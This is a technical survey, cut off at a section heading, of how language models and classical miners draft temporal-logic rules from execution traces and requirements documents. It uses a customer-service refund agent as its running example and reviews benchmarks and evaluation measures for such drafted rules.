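# Language models that draft temporal specifications from execution traces and documentation

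## Execution traces, temporal formulas and ways to judge a drafted rule

A temporal specification is a rule about the order in which events may or must happen, such as "close every file you open" or "verify the customer's identity before any refund." Engineers use these rules to check designs before they are built and to monitor running systems for violations. Writing the rules is slow and requires fluency in formal logic, so for more than two decades researchers have built programs that infer them instead. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) covers 110 papers on the subject.

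Large language models can now draft these rules. A user gives the model a requirements document, a manual or a record of past runs, and the model proposes a rule in English or directly in a formal language. Once somebody accepts the draft, a monitor, which is a program that reads events as they happen, can use it to report or block violations by another system. That system may well be an AI agent that spends money or deletes files on a person's behalf. It is hard to judge a draft by reading it, because two formulas that look nearly alike can permit quite different behaviour.

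### From a log to a formula

An execution trace is the ordered record of events from one run of a system. For an agent, the events are its tool calls and their results. For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with one tool that checks a customer's identity and another that pays out refunds. The shop's requirement is "The agent must verify the customer's identity before it issues a refund." A typical session might produce the trace ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩.

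The words *greet*, *verify* and *refund* are atomic propositions here, basic statements that are true or false at each step. A labelling function determines which of them hold at each line of the raw log. If it makes *verify* true whenever the agent calls the identity tool, then a check that the customer fails still counts as verification. Grounding, the matching of a requirement's words to the propositions that a system records, can go wrong even when the rest of the formula is correct.

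Most work on drafted rules uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe as the de facto standard for reasoning about sequences of events. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Its original semantics concerns runs that never end. A customer-service session does end, and the finite-trace version, LTLf, fits it better. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its exact clauses. Number the steps of a trace from 0 to *last*, and let φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

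- X φ ("next") holds at step i if i < *last* and φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, so φ must hold now or at some later step of the trace.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, so φ must hold from now to the end.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") abbreviates G φ ∨ (φ U ψ). It differs from "until" in one respect: ψ need never happen, provided φ holds to the end.

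A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

Some temporal formulas change meaning when traces are finite. On an infinite run, G F φ requires φ to hold infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it requires only that φ hold at the last step. No finite trace satisfies G X φ, because the last step has no successor. Someone who copies a textbook formula for infinite runs into a monitor for finite sessions may therefore get a different rule without an error message.

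### Three drafts of one requirement

Here are three formulas that a drafter might plausibly offer for the refund requirement:

- the weak-until draft, (¬refund) W verify;
- the until draft, (¬refund) U verify;
- the eventually draft, G(refund → F verify).

Three short sessions are enough to tell them apart.

| Session | (¬refund) W verify | (¬refund) U verify | G(refund → F verify) |
|---|---|---|---|
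| ⟨greet, answer, close⟩ | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩ | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩ | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The weak-until draft gives the right verdict on every line of the table. The until draft wrongly rejects the session in which a customer asks a question, gets an answer and leaves, because "until" requires a verification even when nobody wants a refund. The other two drafts accept that session. The session ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩ separates the weak-until draft, which rejects it, from the eventually draft, which allows the agent to pay the refund before checking the customer's identity. The eventually draft makes a worse mistake on the bottom line, where it rejects the conduct the shop asked for because F requires a verification after the refund and none follows.

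The weak-until draft is also a safety property, which means that every violating trace has a beginning that no continuation can fix. Once the agent has refunded an unverified customer, no later event can make the session comply, so a monitor can block the refund call when the agent makes it. A monitor running the eventually draft cannot report a violation at that point, because verification might still come. It can detect the violation only when the session closes, after the refund has been paid. The until draft is mixed, because a monitor can block an early refund but can establish that verification is missing only when the session closes.

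A correct rule can take several forms. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, point out that ¬y W x is the same as F y → (¬y U x), which says that if y ever happens, it does not happen before x. With a past-time operator, one could also write "always, if there is a refund now, there has been a verification now or earlier". These three formulas are semantically equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same traces, but comparing them as strings would mark two of them wrong. A proper comparison checks whether each formula logically implies the other. That problem is PSPACE-complete, as De Giacomo and Vardi recall, so the worst case can take a very long time, but rules with a handful of operators are quick to compare. Checking implication also shows whether a wrong draft is too strict or too loose. The until draft implies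 the weak-until draft but not the reverse, so it is too strict and forbids some harmless sessions as well as everything it should forbid. The weak-until and eventually drafts do not imply each other in either direction.

Even a formula with the right structure can miss part of a requirement if its propositions leave out relevant details. If one session serves two customers, (¬refund) W verify allows refunds to both after a single verification. Whoever wrote the requirement presumably did not have this case in mind, and the trace cannot show whose identity the agent checked unless the proposition includes the customer.

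### How classical miners find rules

A classical miner infers rules without a language model. The papers that Germiniani and colleagues reviewed used three kinds of input: a model of the system such as its source code, traces of its execution, and earlier specifications, either formal or in plain English. Some miners, such as Daikon and GoldMine, look for conditions on program variables or hardware signals. Three methods are the most important baselines for rules about the order of events.

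The simplest method is to fill in templates. Texada, the tool that Lemieux and Beschastnikh describe, takes a log and an LTL formula with variables in place of events, such as ¬y W x, which means "x always precedes y". It substitutes the event types in the log for x and y in every possible way, checks each resulting formula against each trace, and prints the ones that no trace violates. The user can write any template or pick from 67 ready-made ones. One demonstration uses four short traces of a queue data structure. The traces contain four event types, and distinct variables stand for distinct events by default, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 candidates. Four of these hold on every trace, including the rule a programmer would want, that nothing leaves the queue before something has entered it.

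The number of candidate rules grows quickly as a template gains variables. Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh note in *General LTL Specification Mining* that N event types and M variables give about N^M candidates. If the shop's agent has 12 event types, "x precedes y" yields 12 × 11 = 132 candidates, and a template with three variables yields 1,320. A computer can check that many in moments, but a person needs longer to read the ones that survive.

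Passive learning uses no templates but requires more of the data. The input is a sample S = (P, N), where P is a set of good traces and N is a disjoint set of bad ones. A formula is consistent with S if every trace in P satisfies it and no trace in N does. Neider and Roy define the task as computing a minimal formula consistent with S, where the size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. Without minimality the problem would be trivial, because a learner could find the first step at which each good trace differs from each bad one and combine those differences into a formula that memorises the sample and does not generalise. A well-known method by Neider and Gavran encodes the existence of a consistent formula of size n as a set of logical constraints. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying such constraints, and raises n from 1 until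 the solver finds one.

The refund example shows that a minimal formula can be far from the intended one. Let P contain ⟨greet, answer, close⟩ and ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩, and let N contain ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩. The right rule, (¬refund) W verify, is consistent with this sample and has size four if W counts as one operator. But ¬X refund, "the second event is not a refund", is also consistent and has size three, so a learner that must return a minimal formula cannot return the right rule. Adding the bad session ⟨greet, answer, refund, verify⟩ to N eliminates ¬X refund. However, G F ¬verify, which on finite traces means "the last event is not a verification", is consistent with the enlarged sample and has size four, the same as the right rule.

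Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, give a similar example of a robot that should not get stuck in a dangerous region. From one good and one bad run, a learner may produce the rule that the robot must start in region A and then stay in region B forever. They therefore let the user constrain the form of the formula, for example by requiring it to mention the dangerous region. They also warn that more traces may not help. If every possible run of a program starts at the same instruction, the rule "the run starts at this instruction" fits any number of good runs.

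Bad traces are often unavailable, because nobody wants to let a medical device or a car misbehave just to collect data. Neider and Roy observe that with good traces alone, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which permits everything. They describe a fix by Roy and others, which sets a maximum size and looks for the most specific formula that fits, meaning that no other fitting formula within that size is stricter. This method errs toward rules that are too strict. With a maximum size of one and the two good sessions above, it returns *greet*, which requires every session to open with a greeting.

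A third method infers automata, which are diagrams of states joined by labelled arrows, where every permitted sequence of events is a path. *Mining Specifications*, by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, gave the approach its name in 2002. Its system records a program's calls to a library and cuts each trace into small scenarios that concern the same few objects. It then fits a probabilistic automaton whose arrows are weighted by how often the scenarios use them. A final step removes the rarely used arrows and discards the weights, leaving a plain automaton for a person to inspect. Such a miner can still recover the correct protocol from a network program with a bug that makes it exit without closing its connection under a rare condition, since most runs do close it.

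All of this assumes that common behaviour is usually correct. If the shop's agent skips verification in one refund out of a hundred, the pruning step removes the shortcut, but if the agent skips it in half of them, the shortcut becomes part of the specification. Pruning is also liable to remove legitimate but rare paths, such as the refund of a very large order after a manager's approval.

### What a log leaves open

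If the shop runs the template "x precedes y" over its log, and every session in it opens with a greeting, the results include "verify precedes refund". They also include "greet precedes refund", with just as much evidence, and ten more rules in which a greeting precedes something else. The queue demonstration has the same flaw, since three of Texada's four findings there record only that creating the queue comes first. "Greet precedes refund" describes the log accurately, but a monitor enforcing it would block a verified customer's refund if a colleague had handed the session over after the greeting.

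Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on 87 traces of a stack, a data structure from which a program "pops" the items it has "pushed". The tool output the rule that a pop precedes every push, which was true of those traces but is the opposite of what anyone would write in a manual. They concede that Texada served them well because they knew which correct rules they were looking for, and that it may be hard in general to tell correct findings from incorrect ones.

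A small number of clean sessions is weak evidence of the agent's habits, leaving aside what it ought to do. Suppose 20 logged sessions contain a refund and the agent verifies the customer first in all 20. If sessions are independent and each breaks the rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14, so at 95% confidence the violation rate could still be as high as about 14%. Bringing the bound under 1% takes 299 clean refund sessions, and if one session in fifty involves a refund, the shop needs roughly 15,000 sessions to collect them. These figures are also optimistic if the sessions aren't independent. When sessions share a prompt template, a model version and a narrow group of test customers, 20 of them may provide only as much information as five independent ones.

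By the same arithmetic, a false rule can pass by chance. A habit that the agent keeps in nine sessions out of ten has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of showing no exception in 20 relevant sessions. With 132 candidates, a few such cases are likely.

Rare events cause a different problem because they may not appear in the log. Suppose the shop also requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros, but no customer in the log asked for such a refund. Texada takes its event types from the log, so it never forms the candidate "approve precedes large refund". If somebody adds *large refund* as an event type by hand, that candidate survives, but so does every other candidate in which something precedes a large refund, including "close precedes large refund". No trace contains a large refund, so none violates these candidates.

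Such rules hold vacuously because the situation they govern never arises, so their truth gives no information. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) uses the example that a grant eventually follows every request, which is vacuously true of a system where nobody ever sends a request. The paper proposes testing whether each part of the formula affects its truth value, and producing an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. For the refund rule, ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩ is an interesting witness, but ⟨greet, answer, close⟩ is not.

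Specification miners count how often a log tests a rule. In Texada, a rule's support potential is the number of steps at which the log could have falsified it, its support is the number of those steps at which the log did not, and its confidence is support divided by support potential. Lemieux and colleagues caution that a naive count for "q always follows p" gives a perfect score to a trace that contains neither p nor q. Texada has an option to suppress such vacuous findings by requiring a support of at least one. This is sensible for miners, but it would also remove a valid rule about large refunds if the log contained no large refunds.

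More data of the same sort does not close these gaps. Ammons and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Gold's theorem on learning from correct examples. Any finite list of examples from an infinite set of permitted traces could also have come from a finite set, and the learner has no ground for preferring one set over the other. Adding examples of forbidden traces helps, but often not enough. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) find that for most fragments of LTL over finite traces, a finite set of labelled traces cannot single out one formula up to equivalence, whatever the learner. For instance, no finite set of examples distinguishes "p happens eventually" from every rule of the form "p happens within n steps". This result concerns examples alone, so a learner with another reason to prefer one formula, such as its small size, a user's constraint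 or a sentence in a manual, can still find the right one.

Documents are worth reading alongside logs because the shop's policy manual can contain the rule on large refunds before any customer has asked for one, and can explain that verification is required while a greeting is only a courtesy. But "before it issues a refund" leaves unclear whether one verification covers a second refund an hour later, no tool in the log is named "identity", and the manual may describe last year's process. The log has exact event names in order and shows what the agent did, including its mistakes. When the manual and log disagree, the agent may be breaking the rule or the rule may be out of date, and neither source can settle which. A language model can read both and has some general knowledge of how shops work, which might lead it to discard the greeting rule that a template miner keeps. That knowledge might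 also lead it to draft the rule that shops usually have instead of this shop's rule.

### Measuring the quality of drafts

Researchers score drafted rules in several ways, which measure different things. Where a reference formula exists, semantic equivalence is the strictest test. The until draft fails it despite being close to the reference, and any mistake in the reference carries over into the result. A substitute that needs less computation is to run the draft and the reference on a set of sample traces and count how often they agree. The result then depends on which traces are in the sample. If every sampled session includes a verification, the weak-until and until drafts agree on every trace.

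Faithfulness is a broader idea, the match between the formal rule and what the requirement or its author meant. A draft can be equivalent to the reference but unfaithful if whoever wrote the reference misread the requirement. Testing faithfulness ultimately depends on someone's judgement, perhaps aided by traces like those in the table above.

A set of drafted rules is usually judged by rule precision, the share of drafted rules that are correct, and rule recall, the share of the correct rules that the drafter found. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the correct rules, which someone has to compile. Precision depends on the definition of "correct". A study that counts a rule as correct when no held-out trace violates it will also count vacuous rules and incidental habits such as greetings. Redundant rules distort both measures. "Greet precedes verify" and "verify precedes refund"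 together imply "greet precedes refund", so a drafter that lists all three gets credit for three rules although the third adds no information. Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, criticise existing techniques for examining rules in isolation and propose measuring how far a log complies with a specification as a whole.

Once the rules are in a monitor, they can also be judged by the runs they flag. Alarm precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and alarm recall is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags. Papers often shorten both these and the rule measures to "precision" and "recall", but rule precision is a share of drafted rules and alarm precision is a share of flagged runs, so the same set of rules can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose nine of ten drafts for the shop are correct and the tenth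 is "greet precedes refund". Rule precision is 90%. In 1,000 sessions, the nine correct rules flag all 10 unsafe ones, and the greeting rule flags 90 harmless sessions in which the agent gave a refund without a greeting, so alarm recall is 100% and alarm precision is 10%. If instead only the refund rule is correct and the other nine drafts concern events that never occur, rule precision is 10% but alarm precision is 100%, because only the refund rule raises alarms.

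Unlike rule precision, alarm precision also depends on the share of unsafe runs in the test set. A monitor that catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones has an alarm precision of about 99% on a benchmark where half the runs are unsafe. On a deployed agent with one unsafe run in a thousand, its alarm precision is about 8%.

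## Translating written requirements into temporal formulas: VLTL-Bench and NeuroNL2LTL

In the simplest drafting task, a language model translates one written requirement into one formula. The model is given no log, so it cannot mistake an incidental habit, such as the shop agent's greeting, for a rule. But it must work out the order of events and their names from a sentence. The experiments below all concern temporal formulas, except one on TLA+, a language for describing whole systems.

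An early tool, nl2spec by Cosler and colleagues (2023), prompted a language model to translate a sentence piece by piece, and it let the user correct each partial translation. Many later systems instead separate the temporal pattern of a sentence from its subject matter.

### The steps and their errors

The shop's requirement, "The agent must verify the customer's identity before it issues a refund," is translated in three steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe events with placeholders, which leaves something like "prop_1 must happen before prop_2". Translation turns this pattern into (¬prop_2) W prop_1. Grounding then matches the placeholders to the names in the shop's log, *verify* and *refund*. A parser checks that the result is a well-formed formula, and where a reference formula exists, a solver checks whether the two are equivalent. Lifting helps because "before" means the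 same in a shop as in a warehouse, so a translator trained on lifted sentences needs less data for each new domain.

Lifting can damage a sentence before translation starts. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, asked to copy a sentence with placeholders in it, dropped the word "eventually". Pronouns can also be hard to lift. In the paper's example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the word "it" must get the same placeholder as "asset". The paper's own system, GraFT, leaves the sentence unchanged and uses BERT, a small language model fine-tuned to label each word with the number of the proposition it belongs to, or with 0 if it belongs to none. On texts with 11 to 15 propositions, made by joining shorter texts, BERT lifted at least 95% correctly,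 while GPT-4, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, lifted about 70% correctly.

A grounding error leaves the formula's pattern intact. Suppose the shop's log has one event for quoting a refund and another for paying it. The formula (¬refund_quoted) W verify has the right structure but uses the wrong event. It would stop the agent from quoting a refund to an unverified customer, but would let it pay that customer a refund it had never quoted.

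### VLTL-Bench scores the steps separately

Many translation tests leave out grounding because they supply the propositions or accept placeholders in the answer. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench to measure what they miss. The benchmark has three datasets, covering a warehouse robot, a search-and-rescue robot and a traffic-light controller. All three use the same 43 lifted templates, 36 of them from nl2spec, and each template pairs an English pattern with a formula. A program fills the templates with actions and objects from one of the three settings, and GPT-4o removes sentences that make no sense.

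The datasets are hard for different reasons. The warehouse dataset has 80 kinds of object with varying descriptions, so a translator must recognise that "long chair" means *bench* and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means *wine_glass*. In the rescue dataset, the robot has an action called *avoid*, which a translator can easily confuse with the logical pattern "never".

Every VLTL-Bench entry contains the original and lifted sentences, the lifted and grounded formulas, and two example traces, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Because the entries include the intermediate answers, a researcher can give the translator a correctly lifted sentence and see whether it fails at translation or somewhere else. The researcher can also test the finished formula on the traces without comparing it to another formula, and a user could inspect the traces too.

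VLTL-Bench changed the assessment of three earlier systems. NL2TL uses a language model to do the lifting and T5, a small translation model trained on example pairs, to produce the pattern. NL2LTL matches a sentence to a fixed set of patterns. The scores below are ranges over the three datasets, and the second and third systems use GPT-4.1-mini as the translation model.

| System | Translation of correctly lifted sentences | All steps together |
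|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 100% | 46–60% |
| nl2spec | 88–92% | 30–35% |
| NL2LTL | 37–42% | 26–38% |

Most of the loss comes from grounding. The best combination of model and prompt grounded 82% of phrases correctly for the rescue robot, 70% for the traffic lights and 34% for the warehouse. A formula can be correct only if all its propositions are, and all were correct in 69%, 51% and 13% of sentences, respectively.

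These grounding scores came from small models with simple prompts. One prompt gave nine worked examples from all three settings but no list of the system's names, so getting the name *bench* right was partly guesswork. The other gave the full list but only three examples. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 24% to 34% of phrases in the warehouse setting but fell from 67% to 28% in the traffic-light setting. Because the number of examples also changed, the comparison does not show whether the list helps.

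The scores for all steps together also look too high. In the warehouse, NL2TL reached 46% although no tested method grounded more than 13% of sentences completely. The figures in the right-hand column are almost identical to those from a different test in the same paper, which counts a formula as correct if it accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one. That test is weaker than checking equivalence. For example, one warehouse rule requires the robot to be delivering the bench, idling or searching for the wine glass at every moment. A formula with *cup* in place of *wine_glass* still accepts a trace in which the robot always idles and rejects one in which it does none of these things. If the reported scores do come from this test, the share of fully correct formulas is lower.

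### NeuroNL2LTL

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) includes grounding from the start by giving the system a definition of each proposition along with the requirement, for instance that *p* means "lane departure detected". A model with 3 billion parameters, further trained on technical documents and on pairs of requirements and translations, first writes the rule in restricted English with a fixed grammar, such as "always, if p, then eventually q". A parser then converts this text into LTL without using a language model. Spot, a temporal logic library, checks that at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. If parsing or either check fails, a repair program tries small edits, such as adding a parenthesis. If those also fail, the system returns nothing.

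A final round of reinforcement learning uses the same checks, rewarding the model for output that parses and passes both, and deducting some of the reward for each repair. The reward does not compare the formula with the requirement, so a well-formed formula about the wrong events would receive the full reward. The training still raised the share of formulas equivalent to the reference from 18.2% to 27.8%. The restricted English contributed even more, since without it the share was 16.7%.

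Quansah and Bonnah held back a tenth of VERIFY, a corpus of 218,871 requirements in 13 domains from aerospace to web services, as the test set. The formulas are on average five levels deep and at most 22. GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula for 8.3% of the requirements without examples and for 14.7% with five examples in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 15.4% with five examples. These general models failed mainly at grounding, because they used proposition names that did not match the definitions or invented new ones. Examples improved the form of their output more than its meaning, and GPT-4o's share of well-formed output rose from 67% to 78%.

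Even for the specialised system, the automatic checks caught only a minority of the errors. About 86% of its outputs were well-formed and passed both checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so at most a third of the formulas that a user would receive were right. Among 100 wrong formulas that had passed, 41 applied an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), 28 confused operators such as "until" and "weak until", and 26 had problems with propositions. Better grounding had therefore shifted most of the errors to the formula's temporal pattern.

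### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three other models as part of a system that lets people instruct a robot in English. They suspected that the 43 templates of VLTL-Bench were too few and too simple to show where models fail, so they used Spot to generate random formulas. They removed duplicates and formulas that every run or no run satisfies, which left 897, and added 578 rewritten versions. Fixed rules turned each formula into literal English and three language models paraphrased the result, producing 5,900 pairs of formulas and sentences. All the sentences use placeholders, so the scores measure translation without grounding.

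| Model | New benchmark, no examples | New benchmark, with examples | VLTL-Bench, no examples | VLTL-Bench, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |

The VLTL-Bench columns cannot be used to rank the models. Every score is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that the test used one sentence for each of the 42 distinct formulas. When the models are given no examples, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only two sentences.

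On the larger benchmark, models succeed less often as formulas grow. Bayat and colleagues measured formula size as the number of operators and propositions in the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark, and temporal depth as the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. They also built the smallest Büchi automaton they could for each formula, a state diagram that accepts exactly the infinite runs the formula permits, and counted its states and arrows. For each model, they fitted a regression predicting correct translation from these measures and sentence length. Averaged over the five models, a one-standard-deviation increase in automaton size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, with the other measures held fixed. The factor was 0.65 for formula size and 0.77 for temporal depth. The length of the English sentence mattered little, so models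 are more likely to correctly translate a long sentence with a simple pattern than a short one with a complicated pattern.

The refund rule is at the easy end of this scale. Written without W, which the prompt does not include, it has a total of eight operators and propositions, and none of its temporal operators are nested. The largest formula in the benchmark has a total of 80, and the deepest has nine nested temporal operators.

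Grounding still reduces accuracy considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 48.4% of the time when Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a robot's map and phrased the sentences as instructions. The five colours are an easy vocabulary, and GPT-5.4-mini, which did the rephrasing, may have changed the meaning of some instructions.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements that people had written for real projects. The requirements came from seven specification documents. Each model produced five formulas per requirement, and Newcomb and Ochoa graded all 450 by hand. They conclude that general models can be useful in practice as assistants for this work. Fifteen requirements are too few to estimate an error rate, but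 they are closer to what engineers would write than paraphrases of random formulas are.

### A harder target language

A TLA+ specification contains much more than one rule. It defines a system's possible starting states, every step the system can take, and the properties that should hold. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) collected 205 specifications, used most of them for examples and tuning, and tested 30 models on 26. A parser checked the form of each output, and a model checker then searched the reachable states of a finite version of the system for violations of the stated properties.

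Under any prompting method, at most 26.6% of the outputs from the 25 open-weight models parsed, and at most 8.6% passed the model checker. GPT-5 did best among the five proprietary models, with all 26 of its specifications parsing and seven passing the model checker.

The comparison between prompting methods is unreliable. Under three of the four methods, no output from an open-weight model passed the model checker, but the paper attributes at least 97% of these failures to infrastructure problems, such as modules the checker could not find. Passing is also weaker evidence than the label "semantic correctness" suggests, because a specification can satisfy its stated properties and still describe a different system from the one in the text.

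Many of the parser errors were elementary. Models wrote `∧` where TLA+ requires `/\`, ended lines with semicolons as in Java, or left chat formatting marks in the file. Only hundreds of public TLA+ examples exist, so models carry over habits from more common languages.

### What a grammar can repair

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents these errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The decoder sets the score of any token the grammar forbids at that point to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. In GraFT, this cuts the choice from about 32,000 tokens to at most 20.

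GraFT applies the same restriction during training. The usual loss for a correct token *y* with score z_y is −log(exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_v)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. GraFT sums only over permitted tokens, so its loss is never larger than the usual one, and the model is trained only to distinguish the correct token from other permitted tokens. With 500 training examples, GraFT translated 85% to 98% of sentences correctly on three older datasets, compared with 80% to 93% for NL2TL with GPT-4o-mini. Part of this advantage may come from GraFT's better lifting.

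The refund example shows the limit of the method, which accepts the weak-until, until and eventually drafts alike. The decoder permits all three because they are well-formed, and they pass NeuroNL2LTL's checks because some runs satisfy each draft and others violate it.

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, measured what each kind of help contributes. Their toolchain is for models small enough to run on a company's own machines, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It can put the grammar in the prompt, constrain the decoder, retrieve similar translated sentences as examples and return parser errors to the model. On 70 requirements, Qwen2.5-14B gave these results:

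| Help given | Well-formed | Equivalent to reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| Grammar in the prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% |
| Grammar in the prompt, constrained decoder | 97.1% | 50.0% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 95.7% | 75.7% |

Putting the grammar in the prompt made this model much worse. The decoder made the formulas well-formed again but recovered only part of the meaning, and retrieval recovered the rest. For the weaker Mistral-Nemo-12B, the decoder raised the share of well-formed formulas from 17% to 86% and the share of equivalent formulas from 6% to 27%. Adding retrieved examples of translated sentences raised the equivalent share to 67%, a larger gain than the decoder's.

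LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas is contradictory. Given "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", it finds that no run can satisfy all three. When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "there is never a request". The set was still contradictory, but now because of the mistranslation, so the check can expose translation errors as well as conflicting requirements. It exposes an error only when the mistranslated rule contradicts another rule, so a shop whose only rule is the "eventually" draft would get no warning.

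### Why published accuracies differ so much

NL2TL scored 100% on the lifted sentences of VLTL-Bench and 6.8% on VERIFY. The two evaluations seem to have used different versions of NL2TL, but most of the gap probably comes from differences between the benchmarks. VERIFY requires grounding, has deeper formulas, and covers subjects outside NL2TL's training data. For VLTL-Bench, NL2TL's translation model had been trained on sentences from the same templates.

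Training on sentences like those in the test also makes a large difference elsewhere. With 2,000 training examples from each of three datasets, GraFT scored above 99% on all of them. When it was trained on two and tested on the third, it scored 63%, 41% or 21%, depending on which dataset was left out. In this experiment it also scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it was trained on, so the change of dataset doesn't fully explain the drop.

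Retrieved examples can have the same effect. On the 36 hard sentences of the nl2spec benchmark, LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B scored 75%. Fifteen of those sentences shared a template with an example in LTLGuard's retrieval store. When Andresel and colleagues removed these examples, the score fell to 50%.

Scores also depend on which interpretation of a sentence the reference formula encodes. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", one reference formula was G F *safe*, which on infinite runs requires the system to return to a safe state again and again. A model that wrote F *safe*, arguably the more natural reading, got no credit. LTLGuard's score on the nl2spec sentences rose from 50% to 64% when Andresel and colleagues accepted any plausible interpretation. Similarly, a sentence in VLTL-Bench requires that when one event occurs and a second comes right after it, a third follows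 immediately. Its reference formula begins with "always", although the sentence does not.

Generated sentences can be wrong outright. After reviewing the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. Without such a review, a benchmark may count many faulty sentences as translation errors.

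Claude Opus 4.7's 48% on robot instructions is probably the most relevant of these figures for estimating how a strong general model would do on a new system's rules, because it includes grounding and does not depend on training with the test's templates. However, the test's formulas were randomly generated, and a team's own rules are likely to be simpler.

### Translators that can abstain

At such error rates, a translator would be more useful if it returned nothing when its formula is likely to be wrong. ConformalNL2LTL, an earlier system, builds a formula in steps and passes uncertain steps to a stronger model or to the user. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate step that accepts or rejects the output of any translator. It gives each translation a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Half of the score measures how much repeated translations of the same sentence disagree,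 and the other half measures how far the formula, translated back into English, departs from the original sentence.

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for calibrating such decisions, sets the cut-off. The user chooses a risk budget α and supplies *n* requirements with known reference formulas. For any cut-off, let *k* be the number of calibration examples that the system would accept despite a wrong translation. The method picks the highest cut-off for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. With 199 examples and a budget of 5%, *k* can be up to nine. With fewer than 19 examples, no cut-off meets a 5% budget, even when *k* is zero, so the system abstains on every input.

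The guarantee is that a new translation has at most probability α of being both accepted and wrong. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new requirements, so a particular calibration set may do worse. It is also a share of all incoming requirements, not just the accepted ones. Suppose half of a translator's formulas are wrong and α is 5%. With a perfect suspicion score, the system could accept 55% of requirements and still meet the guarantee, and one in eleven accepted formulas would be wrong. With an uninformative score, it could accept only 10% and still meet the guarantee, and half of the accepted formulas would be wrong.

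The method's usefulness therefore depends on the score. Wang and colleagues tested their scores on formulas that GPT-5.2 wrote in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical signals. The score based on disagreement between repeated translations ranked a wrong formula as more suspicious than a right one in about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The back-translation score did so in 63%. With a fine-tuned model and a logic for spatial relations, both scores reached about 87%.

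The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration examples. A shop that calibrates on its returns policy and then translates its warehouse rules breaks this assumption. Wang and colleagues add a screen before translation that rejects requirements unlike those in the calibration set, but it examines only the requirement's text. If the shop splits its refund event into a quote and a payment, the correct grounding changes while the sentences stay the same, so the screen can't detect the change.

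## Extracting rules from manuals and protocol documents: SynthTL, ARTEMIS and SpecLens

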